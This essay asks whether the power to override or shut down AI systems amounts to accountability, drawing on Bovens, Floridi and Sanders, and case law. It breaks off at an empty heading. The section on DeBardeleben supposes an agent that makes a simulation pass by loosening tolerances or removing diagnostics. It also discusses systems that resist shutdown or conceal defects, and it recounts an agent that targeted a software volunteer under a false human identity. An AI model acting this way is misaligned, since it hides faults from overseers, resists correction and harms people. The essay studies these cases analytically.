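# Whether the ability to override or shut down an automated system counts as accountability

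## What do override, shutdown and accountability mean?

An automated system is software or a machine that makes or carries out decisions without a person deciding each one. Examples include programs that score loan applicants, stop benefit payments, steer cars, or write and run code. When such a system does harm, people usually respond first by reversing the decision, limiting what the system may do, or switching it off. Lawmakers have begun to insist that people be able to do this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt machines, cites the "stop" button in the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act.

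Accountability concerns what the people and organisations behind the system owe to others after they have acted. They may have to explain themselves and answer questions, and they may face a penalty. However, Lechterman (2021) observed in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that hardly any two writers on AI use the word in the same way, and that they often talk past each other as a result.

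### From one decision to the whole system

An override is the mildest intervention, in which a person replaces or reverses a single output and the system keeps running. A caseworker who approves a claim that the software rejected has overridden it. The power to override usually belongs to whoever watches the system for its deployer, the organisation that uses it on other people. The AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits as "high-risk". The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output.

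A constraint limits what the system may do, or who may use it, while it keeps running. Developers and deployers impose most constraints. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Regulators can impose them too. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 79*, national authorities can restrict or prohibit a risky system if its operator fails to correct it.

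Suspension halts the whole system until some date or condition. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021. "Shutdown" in the broad sense includes suspension. In the narrow sense, it is a separate step on the scale, in which somebody turns the system off and leaves open whether it will return. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, after it began producing racist posts. A court can order a shutdown, and an overseer with a stop button can carry one out immediately.

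Permanent withdrawal means taking a system out of use for good. Normally only the developer can do this, and the European Commission's text of *Article 20* requires a developer whose high-risk system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An agency can also force a developer to act. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But as Perez points out, a company can copy a model quickly, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that it has deleted every copy. The FTC had to rely on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had deleted the models.

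### Having the power and using it

A person can hold any of these powers and never use them. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, though anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

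Perez uses this case to separate the technical means of stopping a machine from the authority to stop it. The riders had both, but often one party has the means and another has the authority. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The government claimed the authority and Anthropic had the controls, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

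To see how often harmful AI systems get stopped at all, Perez had two language models independently code cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Of the 1,213 incidents in the final set, 972 (80%) showed no stop. In 340 of those, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible but some part of it was missing, and in 506 of these the missing part was legal or institutional authority. Where something did halt the system, it was rarely a switch inside the machine:

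| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| Order from an agency or government | 58 |
| Court order | 41 |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| Technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

These figures are rough. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents before Perez settled the disagreements. Perez also classed deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority by convention, which raises the 506 figure. What counts as a "stop" is also debatable. Uber's suspension after the fatal crash counts, but a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one hit a child does not. It still seems safe to say that unused stops are common.

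The law can turn a power into a duty. Article 14 gives the overseer the ability to intervene but doesn't specify when to use it. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system, and inform its provider and the authorities, when they have reason to think it presents a risk. Neither rule is binding yet. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reported that the EU had postponed them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside other products.

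### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made England's property holders give a count of what they possessed, which his agents listed in the Domesday Books. The direction has since reversed, and citizens now expect to call their rulers to account. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, recounts this history before giving the definition that much later work adopts. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), he distinguished two uses of it. Some people use it for a virtue, meaning that an official is open, fair and responsive. Others use it for a mechanism through which somebody can call the official to account afterwards, and his definition concerns this second use.

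It has two parties. The actor is a person or organisation that has done something. The forum is whoever can demand an account of it, for instance a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional tribunal. Bovens counts seven elements:

1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum.
2. The actor has an obligation in it.
3. The obligation is to explain and justify.
4. The subject is the actor's own conduct.
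5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement.
7. The actor may face consequences.

Scholars dispute the seventh element, that the actor may face consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees because he sees no difference between being held to account and merely handing over information unless a sanction is possible. A minister whom parliament questions and then clears has still been accountable, since parliament could have imposed a sanction. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but may still get people compensated, and because a forum may also reward good conduct. His list includes fines, criminal penalties, a ruined reputation and a veto, where the forum blocks or changes the actor's decision. If bad publicity is enough, almost any public questioning will meet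 the seventh element, so it excludes fewer cases than the argument for it suggests.

Answerability is only part of accountability. It is the duty to explain and justify, without the consequences. Transparency is weaker still, because an agency can publish everything without any particular body reading it and asking questions. Publication may also fail to inform. Lechterman recalls that when Reddit released the code that moderated its content, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

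Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be penalised, with or without fault. A company can pay a claim in full and never explain what went wrong. Responsibility is the link between an agent and an outcome that makes praise or blame fitting, and philosophers disagree about how it relates to accountability. On one view, nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Lechterman reports that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum held that a person can be accountable without being responsible, for example when a subordinate, a pet or a machine caused the harm. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders went further and argued that an AI system can itself be accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. On Bovens's definition, deletion would meet at most the requirement for consequences, since the deleted program has explained nothing to anyone.

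Of the concepts related to accountability, control is the most relevant to a stop button, and some theorists define accountability in terms of it. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Other forms of control, such as orders, budgets and regulations, direct what an organisation does but don't in themselves make it explain its conduct to anyone.

### An invented benefits system

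Suppose a benefits agency uses an automated system to find people who no longer qualify, and the system wrongly stops payments of 300 a month to each of 1,000 people who do qualify. After six months the agency notices, switches the system off and restarts the payments. The shutdown prevents further losses of 300,000 a month, which is a good reason to act fast. But it doesn't repay the 1,800 that each claimant has already lost, a total of 1.8 million. Nobody has explained the error, and only the claimants have borne its cost.

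In another version of this case, a parliamentary committee with the power to order a shutdown hears about the error. It summons the head of the agency, questions her in public, and concludes that the agency should never have run the system unchecked. The committee then orders the shutdown itself, which is technically identical to the one before.

| Element | The agency switches off by itself | The committee questions the agency and orders the shutdown |
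|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | Courts and parliament exist, but the shutdown involves neither | The agency faces the committee |
| Obligation | None; the agency acts when and how it likes | The head of the agency must appear |
| Explaining and justifying | The agency can stay silent, or call it maintenance | She has to say why the error lasted six months |
| The actor's conduct | The act deals with the software | The hearing deals with how the agency chose, tested and watched it |
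| Questions | Nobody asks any | Members ask them |
| Judgement | None, though outsiders may read the act as an admission | The committee finds against the agency |
| Consequences | The agency gives up a tool by its own choice | The committee overrules the agency's decision to use it |

In the first version, the shutdown meets none of the seven elements. In the second, the hearing provides six and the shutdown is the seventh, because Bovens counts a forum's veto as a consequence. So the shutdown alone doesn't show whether accountability took place, which depends on what came before it. If the committee had ordered the shutdown on the first morning without hearing anyone, it would have exercised control without requiring an account. The first version could also involve some unseen accountability inside the agency. If the director had made the head of the fraud unit explain the error, with that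 official's job at stake, before turning the system off, the director would have been a forum.

Even the committee does not return the 1.8 million to the victims. Bovens separates the question of whether an arrangement counts as accountability from whether it is good enough, and his definition does not require repayment. The committee could have ordered repayment as a further consequence, but the definition is met without it. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between ending a wrong and repairing it.

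### Whom to summon

It was easy for the committee to decide to call the head of the agency, but it would be harder to work out who caused the error. An outside company wrote the software, a second agency supplied faulty income records, an official chose the score at which the system would stop a payment, and a minister who has since left office approved the purchase. Perhaps none of them did anything outrageous. This is known as the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot work out who should answer for it, or for how much.

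Bovens describes four ways for a forum to decide whom to hold responsible within an organisation. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do, without looking for individuals. It can blame the minister or director for what everyone below them did. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which he thinks suits only special cases such as small cabinets, since it treats the clerk who typed up the figures the same as the official who ordered the fraud. Or it can judge each person by what that person did. He finds this last approach the fairest, but it also needs the most evidence. For the 1.8 million, treating the agency as one actor looks the most practical, because claimants don't need to know which official chose the score in order to be paid. If the committee wants to discipline someone, it has to find out who did what.

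The evidence of an error may not be kept for long. Article 26 will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose warrants it or another law requires it. In the invented case the error ran for exactly six months, so an agency that kept logs for only the minimum period could start losing the earliest ones in the week it switched the system off.

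AI makes the search harder because systems draw on outside datasets and on software components of unknown origin, and people combine and repackage models over time. Lechterman thinks that better record-keeping would solve some of these cases, but that in others the chain is too tangled for anyone to separate the contributions. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim. Starting from Bovens's definition, it argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave no actor who could fill the answering role, however hard a forum tries, until the arrangement changes. The team drew up 20 warning signs from published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in a case involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The count is best read as an illustration, since the same team wrote the questions and answered them from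 three public documents. The case itself is stronger evidence than the count. An OpenClaw agent targeted a volunteer who maintained a piece of software and had rejected its contribution. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator remained unidentifiable. A website could have stopped the agent there by blocking its account, but would still have had nobody to question.

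## Why do some theorists count the power to stop an agent as accountability?

Some political scientists define accountability as control, so anyone who can direct or remove an agent already holds it to account. In the philosophy of computing, Floridi and Sanders argue separately that a program can itself be accountable. The two arguments concern different agents. In the invented benefits case, the first applies most naturally to the head of the agency, and the second applies to the software.

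### Accountability as control

The political argument starts from delegation. In a parliamentary democracy, as Bovens describes it, voters hand power to representatives, who hand most of it to ministers, who hand much of theirs to civil servants. At each step a principal lets an agent (here meaning a delegate, not software) act on its behalf. The agent usually knows more about its work than the principal does and may want different things, so it can misuse the power. Theorists of delegation hold that the purpose of accountability is to let the principal prevent or correct this misuse, and that the ability to change what the agent does serves that purpose. The political scientist Arthur Lupia, whom Bovens quotes, therefore calls an agent accountable to a principal "if the principal can exercise control over the agent".

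Lupia was writing about governments, but the definition extends easily to a stop button, because the power to halt an agent is a kind of control. If control is enough for accountability, an agent is accountable to any principal who can halt it, even one who never uses the power. On this view, a minister is accountable to a parliament that can dismiss him, whether or not anyone has questioned him.

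Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, treated controllability as only one of five dimensions of accountability, alongside transparency, liability, responsibility and responsiveness. He studied ICANN, the body that administers the internet's address directory, whose critics all demanded accountability but meant different things by it. Koppell argued that such conflicting expectations make an organisation less effective, a condition he called "multiple accountabilities disorder".

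This scheme gives some support to the view that a stop button counts as accountability, but less than it may seem. Controllability concerns whether an organisation does what its principal wants, and a system that has to be switched off because it is harming people has usually already failed to do that. Switching it off also does not create liability, which concerns whether anyone faces consequences.

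Bovens objects that each of Koppell's five dimensions is a broad idea, and that nobody can measure them all on one scale. He also thinks they are different sorts of thing. Transparency helps a forum hold someone accountable, and responsiveness is a standard for judging how an organisation behaved, but neither is part of the accountability relationship itself.

He answers Lupia with his distinction between accountability and other forms of control, and cites Richard Mulgan, another scholar of public administration, in support. A finance ministry can control an agency by halving its budget, without hearing any explanation from it. Control can also come before the agent acts, whereas an account concerns what the agent has already done.

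Accountability can also exist with little control. A court that tries a minister for corruption did not appoint him and cannot tell him how to run his department, but it can make him explain himself and can convict him. Bovens counts courts and professional tribunals as forums, although neither is the actor's principal. Lupia's definition excludes them unless the power to punish is enough to make a court a principal, which would be a very broad use of the term.

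A defender of Lupia can answer part of this. Explanations are of little use if nobody can act on them, and Bovens accepts this by requiring that the actor may face consequences. Control and explanation also often occur together. Bovens cites the Danish parliament's committee on European affairs, an active body that can make ministers justify their positions before they leave for Brussels and make them change those positions if the justification fails. He admits that the line between policy-making and accountability is thin in such cases.

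The better answer is that control requires knowledge. A principal who cannot find out what an agent is doing cannot direct it, so a principal with real control must already have some way of making the agent report. This partly defends the definition against the example of the silent budget cut, since a ministry that cuts blindly has little control. But it also weakens the case for counting a stop button as accountability. The benefits agency could have switched off its software on any day of the six months in which the software wrongly stopped payments, but it didn't know that it needed to. If control requires knowledge, the agency lacked control even though it could switch the software off.

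Even when control is informed, it matters who holds it. Lechterman borrows the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between two kinds of accountability. "Agent accountability" is what a delegate owes to whoever gave it the job. "Forensic accountability" concerns harm and blame under general moral or legal standards, and an injured stranger can demand it. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found to be very accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Lupia's definition covers only agent accountability, so it allows software with an off switch to be fully accountable to the agency that runs it even if the 1,000 claimants have no standing.

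Still, the operator's control matters to the claimants. Lechterman agrees with observers who think that if an AI system isn't accountable to its own designers and operators, nobody else can realistically hold it to account. A parliament's order to stop an agency's software achieves nothing if the agency can't stop it. This is a strong reason to require a stop function, and it's compatible with Bovens's view that the agency still has to explain itself.

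### Floridi and Sanders on accountable programs

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, were responding to the problem of many hands in software. Managers and testers shape a program as well as its authors, other people maintain it for years, and some programs change as they learn. Floridi and Sanders concluded that investigators cannot always find a human who is accountable for what a program did. They proposed to widen the class of accountable agents, in these steps:

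1. Whether something is an agent depends on which of its features an observer records. They call the set of recorded features a "level of abstraction".
2. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptive (its experience can change the rules by which it changes state).
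3. An agent is a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil.
4. A moral agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome is morally good or bad.
5. To be responsible as well, and so open to praise or blame, it would need the right mental states, such as intentions.
6. Some programs satisfy the conditions for accountability without having those mental states. They are therefore accountable but not responsible.

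To support the third step, Floridi and Sanders imagine an observer watching two carers in a hospital through a camera. Both respond to their patients, make flexible decisions and learn from past treatments. One kills a patient and the other cures her. One carer is human and the other is artificial, but the observer can't tell which is which. They argue that if the observer accepts one as a moral agent, he can't justify refusing the other based on what the camera shows.

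Some theorists use more familiar cases to separate accountability from responsibility. Oedipus killed his father despite trying hard not to, so they argue that he was the source of the evil but not to blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person has done some good, even though it was a game to the dog. Parents correct small children long before the children are old enough to deserve blame.

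Floridi and Sanders also offer a way to score a program's morality. People choose a measure of its behaviour and a limit, and the program is morally good if it stays within the limit. An email filter, for instance, is good if it misplaces no more than an agreed share of messages. If the limit is 1% and the filter misplaces 150 messages out of 10,000, its error rate is 1.5%, so it is morally bad. Floridi and Sanders say that humans have to set the limit. For a benefits system, that would mean deciding how many eligible people may wrongly lose their payments. Whoever made that decision would have a lot to explain, even if the software stayed within the limit.

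Floridi and Sanders discuss stopping an agent only at the end of their argument. Communities censure people by expressing disapproval to change their behaviour, by isolating them and, at the extreme, by executing them. Floridi and Sanders propose three equivalents for programs: monitoring and modification, removal to a disconnected part of the network, and deletion without a backup. They compare these to the options that anti-virus software offers for an infected file, such as repair, quarantine and deletion.

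According to Lechterman's summary, a program can be accountable because of these sanctions. But the definition in the fourth step mentions only the source of an outcome and its moral quality, so a harmful program that nobody could switch off would be exactly as accountable as one that had an off switch. Deletion is a way to treat a program that is already accountable. Floridi and Sanders therefore offer less support for the claim that a stop function supplies accountability than the usual summary suggests.

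They also deny that these measures are punishment, comparing the re-engineering of a harmful program to raising the banks of a river that floods. This is a large concession, because they promised a kind of accountability suited to machines but recommend measures that engineers already take with rivers, which nobody holds accountable.

### What changes when someone reads the code

The dependence on a level of abstraction also causes trouble. Floridi and Sanders discuss Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it might have to move. Each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves, and the operator draws one at random. After a loss the operator removes the beads that Menace played, after a draw he doubles them, and after a win he quadruples them, so Menace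 eventually stops losing.

Menace is an agent at the level of someone who watches a whole tournament and sees its play improve. Someone who watches one game sees no learning, and someone who opens the boxes and reads the manual sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so Menace isn't an agent at either of those levels.

On Floridi and Sanders's theory, a program whose code is secret can be an accountable agent to its users but not to the expert who reads the code to find out what went wrong. This should trouble anyone who wants to investigate a harmful system, since investigators have to examine how it works. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels of abstraction are better than others and that people should choose the one that suits their purpose. Users without access to the code have to judge a program by its behaviour. That seems fair for users, but if the purpose is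 to find out who or what caused a harm, the level that includes the code and its history is surely better.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* develops this objection by comparing the user's view of a program with the designer's. It considers programs controlled by a table of instructions, and how far each can rewrite its own table. If a program can't modify its table at all, the designer's view shows that it isn't a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does.

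### Landmines and learning worms

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson replied to Floridi and Sanders. She agrees that computers matter morally but denies that they are moral agents. She says standard accounts of action have five conditions: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; it does something outwardly; the mental states cause the outward behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. She thinks a computer can plausibly meet all of these except having mental states.

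Johnson illustrates what is missing with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs about a woman named Mary, the same desire to stop her from doing something terrible, and a gun within reach. John forms the intention to act and shoots her, while Jack does not. Johnson attributes the difference to human freedom, which she thinks computers do not have. This is the weakest part of her case. She describes human freedom as mysterious, and says we cannot know whether unpredictable behaviour in a computer resembles it in the morally relevant respect. That supports doubt about whether computers could be agents, but not her firmer conclusion that they never can be.

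The rest of Johnson's argument does not depend on that conclusion. Suppose a landmine kills a child years after a battle, when no soldier is nearby and nobody intended that child's death. Because a designer made the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers placed it there, Johnson attributes the death to the designer, the user and the device acting together. Digging up the other mines would save lives, but it would not reduce how much the designer and the army have to explain.

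She then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better ways in as it goes. Eventually its designer and user no longer know exactly how it works. Floridi and Sanders think the search for an accountable human fails in cases like this. Johnson answers that people who release a program they cannot predict have taken a risk, and that taking the risk is part of their conduct. An investigator can ask why they released the worm without tracing each infection to a particular human decision.

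Floridi and Sanders prefer their own approach because they hope it will make people "less likely to assign responsibility at any cost" and free technological development from a limiting view, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). It makes some sense not to look for a culprit when there isn't one. However, a deleted program can't deal with its own malfunction or make amends for the harm, and the encyclopedia also reports the objection that their approach leaves open who should.

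### Can anyone punish a machine?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon takes part in an atrocity. He argued that the weapon itself cannot be held responsible, because only a being that can suffer can be punished. If engineers one day built a robot that could suffer, it would deserve the same protection as the soldiers it replaced, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, argues against the worry that nobody would be left to punish, calling it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

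A critic of Sparrow can deny that a sanction has to hurt. If its purpose is to prevent a repetition, reprogramming a weapon may work better than imprisoning a soldier. Courts also fine companies, which feel nothing. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* argues instead that censure and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Companies are a difficult example for that view, but they also give little support to the idea that a machine can be sanctioned. A fine changes what a company does because its owners and managers lose money and want to avoid losing more. Similarly, when an agency deletes a program, the program's owners and users bear the loss.

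In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P.F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes people take towards each other. When they deal with each other as responsible adults, they resent injuries, feel gratitude for kindnesses, and expect an apology or a defence. They can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and consider how to manage, treat or restrain someone. A hospital that confines a man during a psychotic episode takes away more of his freedom than a court that fines him for speeding, but only the court holds him responsible. The harshness of a measure is therefore a poor guide to whether it holds anyone responsible. Modifying, disconnecting or deleting a program is like the hospital's confinement of the man, because whoever does it wants the program to behave differently or to stop, and expects no defence from it.

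Daniel Tigard, a philosopher who has defended holding machines partly responsible, starts from the fact that philosophers now recognise several kinds of responsibility. A machine might qualify for one kind without qualifying for all. This makes the contrast with Strawson's responsible adult less sharp, because parents who correct a toddler are partly managing the child and partly treating the child as someone who will soon answer for their actions. Correcting a program that learns could be similar. But parents expect the child to grow into full responsibility, while people who patch a benefits system don't expect that of the system.

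### A dangerous dog and a recalled car

Suppose a dog mauls a child in a park. The authorities can order its owner to muzzle it, confine it or have a vet destroy it. These orders closely match Floridi and Sanders's three censures. The dog is also a better candidate for accountability than most software, since it can suffer, has something like intentions and can learn from a scolding. Yet people ask the owner, not the dog, to explain the attack. The owner may have known that the dog had bitten someone before. On Nissenbaum's view, the owner can be accountable for the attack without being responsible for it. If the dog were a stray, destroying it would still protect other children, but the child's parents would have nobody to question or to send the hospital bill to.

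A recalled car is a harder case for Floridi and Sanders. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 50,000 cars because their braking software sometimes fails, and mechanics install a corrected version. If the software follows fixed rules, it isn't adaptive, so in their view it isn't an agent and isn't accountable. Now suppose the software learns from each driver's habits. It may then count as an agent at the user's level of abstraction, which would make the recall a censure. In both cases the mechanics do the same work for the same reason, and the families of people who died in the crashes want to know when the manufacturer found out. It is hard to see what anyone gains by saying that the car was held to account in the second case.

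As the dog and the car show, a measure against a thing can accompany a measure against a person. The owner may lose the dog and also pay damages. A recall costs the manufacturer money, and the prospect of another may make it more careful. The power to stop a machine can therefore serve indirectly as a sanction on whoever profits from it, provided that a forum uses the power for that purpose and hears them first.

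### Arresting software like a ship

Recent work on AI personhood offers a more practical reason to direct sanctions at the system. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, and they set aside whether a machine is conscious or rational. A society could then make an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote. Their main example is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone.

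Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI system's operating funds or "arrest" its software. Their model is maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship and the authorities can arrest it, though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. Ships move around and can do enormous damage, and their owners may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies. If the owners don't appear in court and pay the claim, the court can order the ship or its cargo sold to pay the judgment.

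The comparison is useful because arresting a ship does more than stop it. The ship is valuable, so its owners have a reason to come and defend themselves, and if they stay away the claimant may still get paid. Arresting software may achieve neither. If a program has caused 100,000 of damage and holds 30,000, seizing all of it leaves the victim 70,000 short. An owner who has kept a copy of the code has little reason to appear. The operator of the OpenClaw agent that targeted a software volunteer would probably not have come forward to recover a blocked account.

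Leibo and colleagues partly anticipate this difficulty. They want AI systems to have a stable address, perhaps through registration or a cryptographic identity, so that people can find the right system and sanction it. Registration could also require each system to carry insurance or a minimum reserve, which would make it more like a ship. But a developer might then register a risky program with the smallest permitted reserve and leave its victims to claim against that. The proposal makes most sense for the systems Leibo and colleagues apply it to, whose owners are dead or impossible to identify.

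### A system that expects to be shut down

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that shutting down a current AI system does not hold it to account. He imagines an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation, which could make the simulation finish by loosening a tolerance or removing the diagnostic that reveals the fault. A human scientist could do the same, but she would know that discovery might damage her career, and that knowledge would affect her before she decided. The agent may predict that its change will hide the fault, but it has no career or professional standing to lose. DeBardeleben describes any later alteration or termination of the agent by engineers as engineering feedback, and says that the real consequences fall on the people and institutions around the system.

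He considers the objection that people already deal with autopilots and medical devices this way, and that the makers and users of these systems answer for them. He thinks the objection is partly right and that his own argument depends on it. But he worries that people may be held liable only after the damage is done, so a deployer also has to build in checks that work beforehand, such as independent approval for risky changes.

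This argument would be weaker if a system changed its behavior because it expected to be shut down. DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might develop a lasting interest in continuing to operate. He says most deployed systems have no such lasting preferences, and a call to a language model often carries no memory of earlier calls unless developers add it. The threat of deleting one copy might also have little effect on a system that aimed only to keep some copy running, which may be why Floridi and Sanders specified deletion without a backup.

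A system that feared deletion would answer part of Sparrow's objection, because the sanction would matter to the system, at least as far as anyone could tell from its behaviour. That alone wouldn't make shutdown a form of accountability, since a threat can deter without the target explaining what it did. A dog that stops stealing food because it expects a scolding has given no account of the earlier thefts. In Strawson's terms, deterrence can be another way of managing the system.

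The case would be closer if the system also had to answer a forum's questions. Language models can already produce explanations of what they did, so a committee could conceivably hold a hearing to question a benefits system, judge its answers and decide whether to delete it. Such a hearing would at least resemble most of Bovens's elements. Johnson and Tigard would presumably disagree about whether the system was under an obligation or merely responding to a threat.

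The committee would also have reason to distrust the system's answers. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep its authority. Human witnesses have similar motives, so courts compare their testimony with documents and other witnesses. The committee would likewise have to check the system's answers against logs and what people say. Even an accurate explanation from the system would cover only its own decisions. The committee would still need the head of the agency to explain why nobody had checked those decisions for six months.

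## Does holding the override make a person responsible for the harm?

Suppose the benefits agency had employed a caseworker who saw every payment the software proposed to stop and could override any of those decisions. If the 1,000 claimants asked who let their payments be stopped, the agency could point to her. It seems fair that she should answer for each wrong decision, because she approved it when she could have prevented it.

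People accept this reasoning in ordinary life. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown can't excuse himself by blaming the current. But the lifeguard could see the swimmer, had time to reach him, knew how to bring him in, and had the job of doing so. Holding an override makes a caseworker responsible only under similar conditions. She must have known that a decision was wrong, or had a fair chance of finding out. She needed time to act and enough skill to tell when the software had erred. She also needed real authority, and a written right to override doesn't give her that if her manager marks her down for using it.

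These conditions matter more for blame than for answerability. A caseworker who met none of them may still have a duty to explain her actions to an inquiry, and her explanation could be the most useful one it hears. If she had forty seconds per case and no access to the income records, the inquiry should next question whoever set those limits.

### Last clear chance and command responsibility

In the 1842 English case *Davies v. Mann*, a man had left his donkey on the highway with its legs tied, and a wagon travelling at a "smartish pace" ran it down. A plaintiff whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident normally recovered nothing, but the court let the owner recover because the wagon driver could still have avoided the donkey by driving with reasonable care. Lawyers developed this ruling into the doctrine of "last clear chance", under which a careless plaintiff can still win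 if the defendant had the final opportunity to prevent the harm.

The person beside a stop button usually has the last opportunity to prevent harm, but under the American version of the rule, that alone does not make her liable. The rule's limits are close to the conditions above. The defendant must have known of the danger, or would have discovered it with the vigilance he already owed the plaintiff. He must also have had an opportunity to avoid the harm and failed to use it with reasonable care. A wagon driver who, through no fault of his own, rounds a bend too late to stop has had no clear chance to avoid the harm.

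The doctrine was also meant only to save careless plaintiffs from losing their whole claim. Once courts could divide a loss according to each side's share of the fault, they had less need for it. California's Supreme Court moved to that system in 1975, in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* Dividing the loss suits automated systems better, because acting last is a poor measure of fault when other people decided how much the last person could see. A jury could put a tenth of the fault on the reviewer and the rest on the agency that bought the software and set her workload.

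Command responsibility in the law of war links power and duty more tightly. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes that his forces commit if he had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power. The last condition was at issue in 2018, when the court's appeals chamber overturned the conviction of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. It did so partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country.

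Article 28 also requires commanders to refer crimes to the authorities for investigation, so a commander who halts a massacre but doesn't report it can still be guilty. Even where the law bases responsibility on the power to stop a harm, a person who stops it may still be held responsible.

The comparison between software and troops is weak in one respect, because a program can't commit a crime for which someone else then answers. The head of the agency is also a closer match for the commander than the caseworker is. Commanders train, order and discipline their troops. The agency head chose the benefits software, set its limits and could withdraw it, while the caseworker does nothing similar.

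### When nobody could have known

Both doctrines require that somebody knew or should have known of the danger. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a machine's ability to learn can mean that nobody involved meets this requirement.

Matthias starts with how responsibility for an ordinary product passes from its maker to its user. The instructions, written or understood, tell the user how the product will behave. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, is not to blame when it drops into a hole.

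Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how difficult each stretch was, and uses this record to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias calls it a "responsibility gap" when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so they aren't simply defects that a more careful programmer would have removed.

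In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejects the idea that an override closes the responsibility gap by putting a person back in control. The software is meant for places without an expert, he argues, and if an expert could check every result, nobody would need it. This argument doesn't hold in general, because many agencies have experts and buy software to save their time, and an expert can check the doubtful cases without repeating all the work. His objection still has some force, though, because the more thoroughly experts check, the less time the software saves.

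The gap also looks smaller once an investigator considers earlier conduct. Johnson made this point about people who release a self-learning worm. Matthias partly concedes it in another footnote, where he says a maker of learning elevators might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning of the dangers. His Mars programmer could have predicted that a vehicle which learns from its mistakes would make some, even if she couldn't have predicted that particular hole. Somebody also decided to let the vehicle learn where one mistake could end the mission.

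### Meaningful human control

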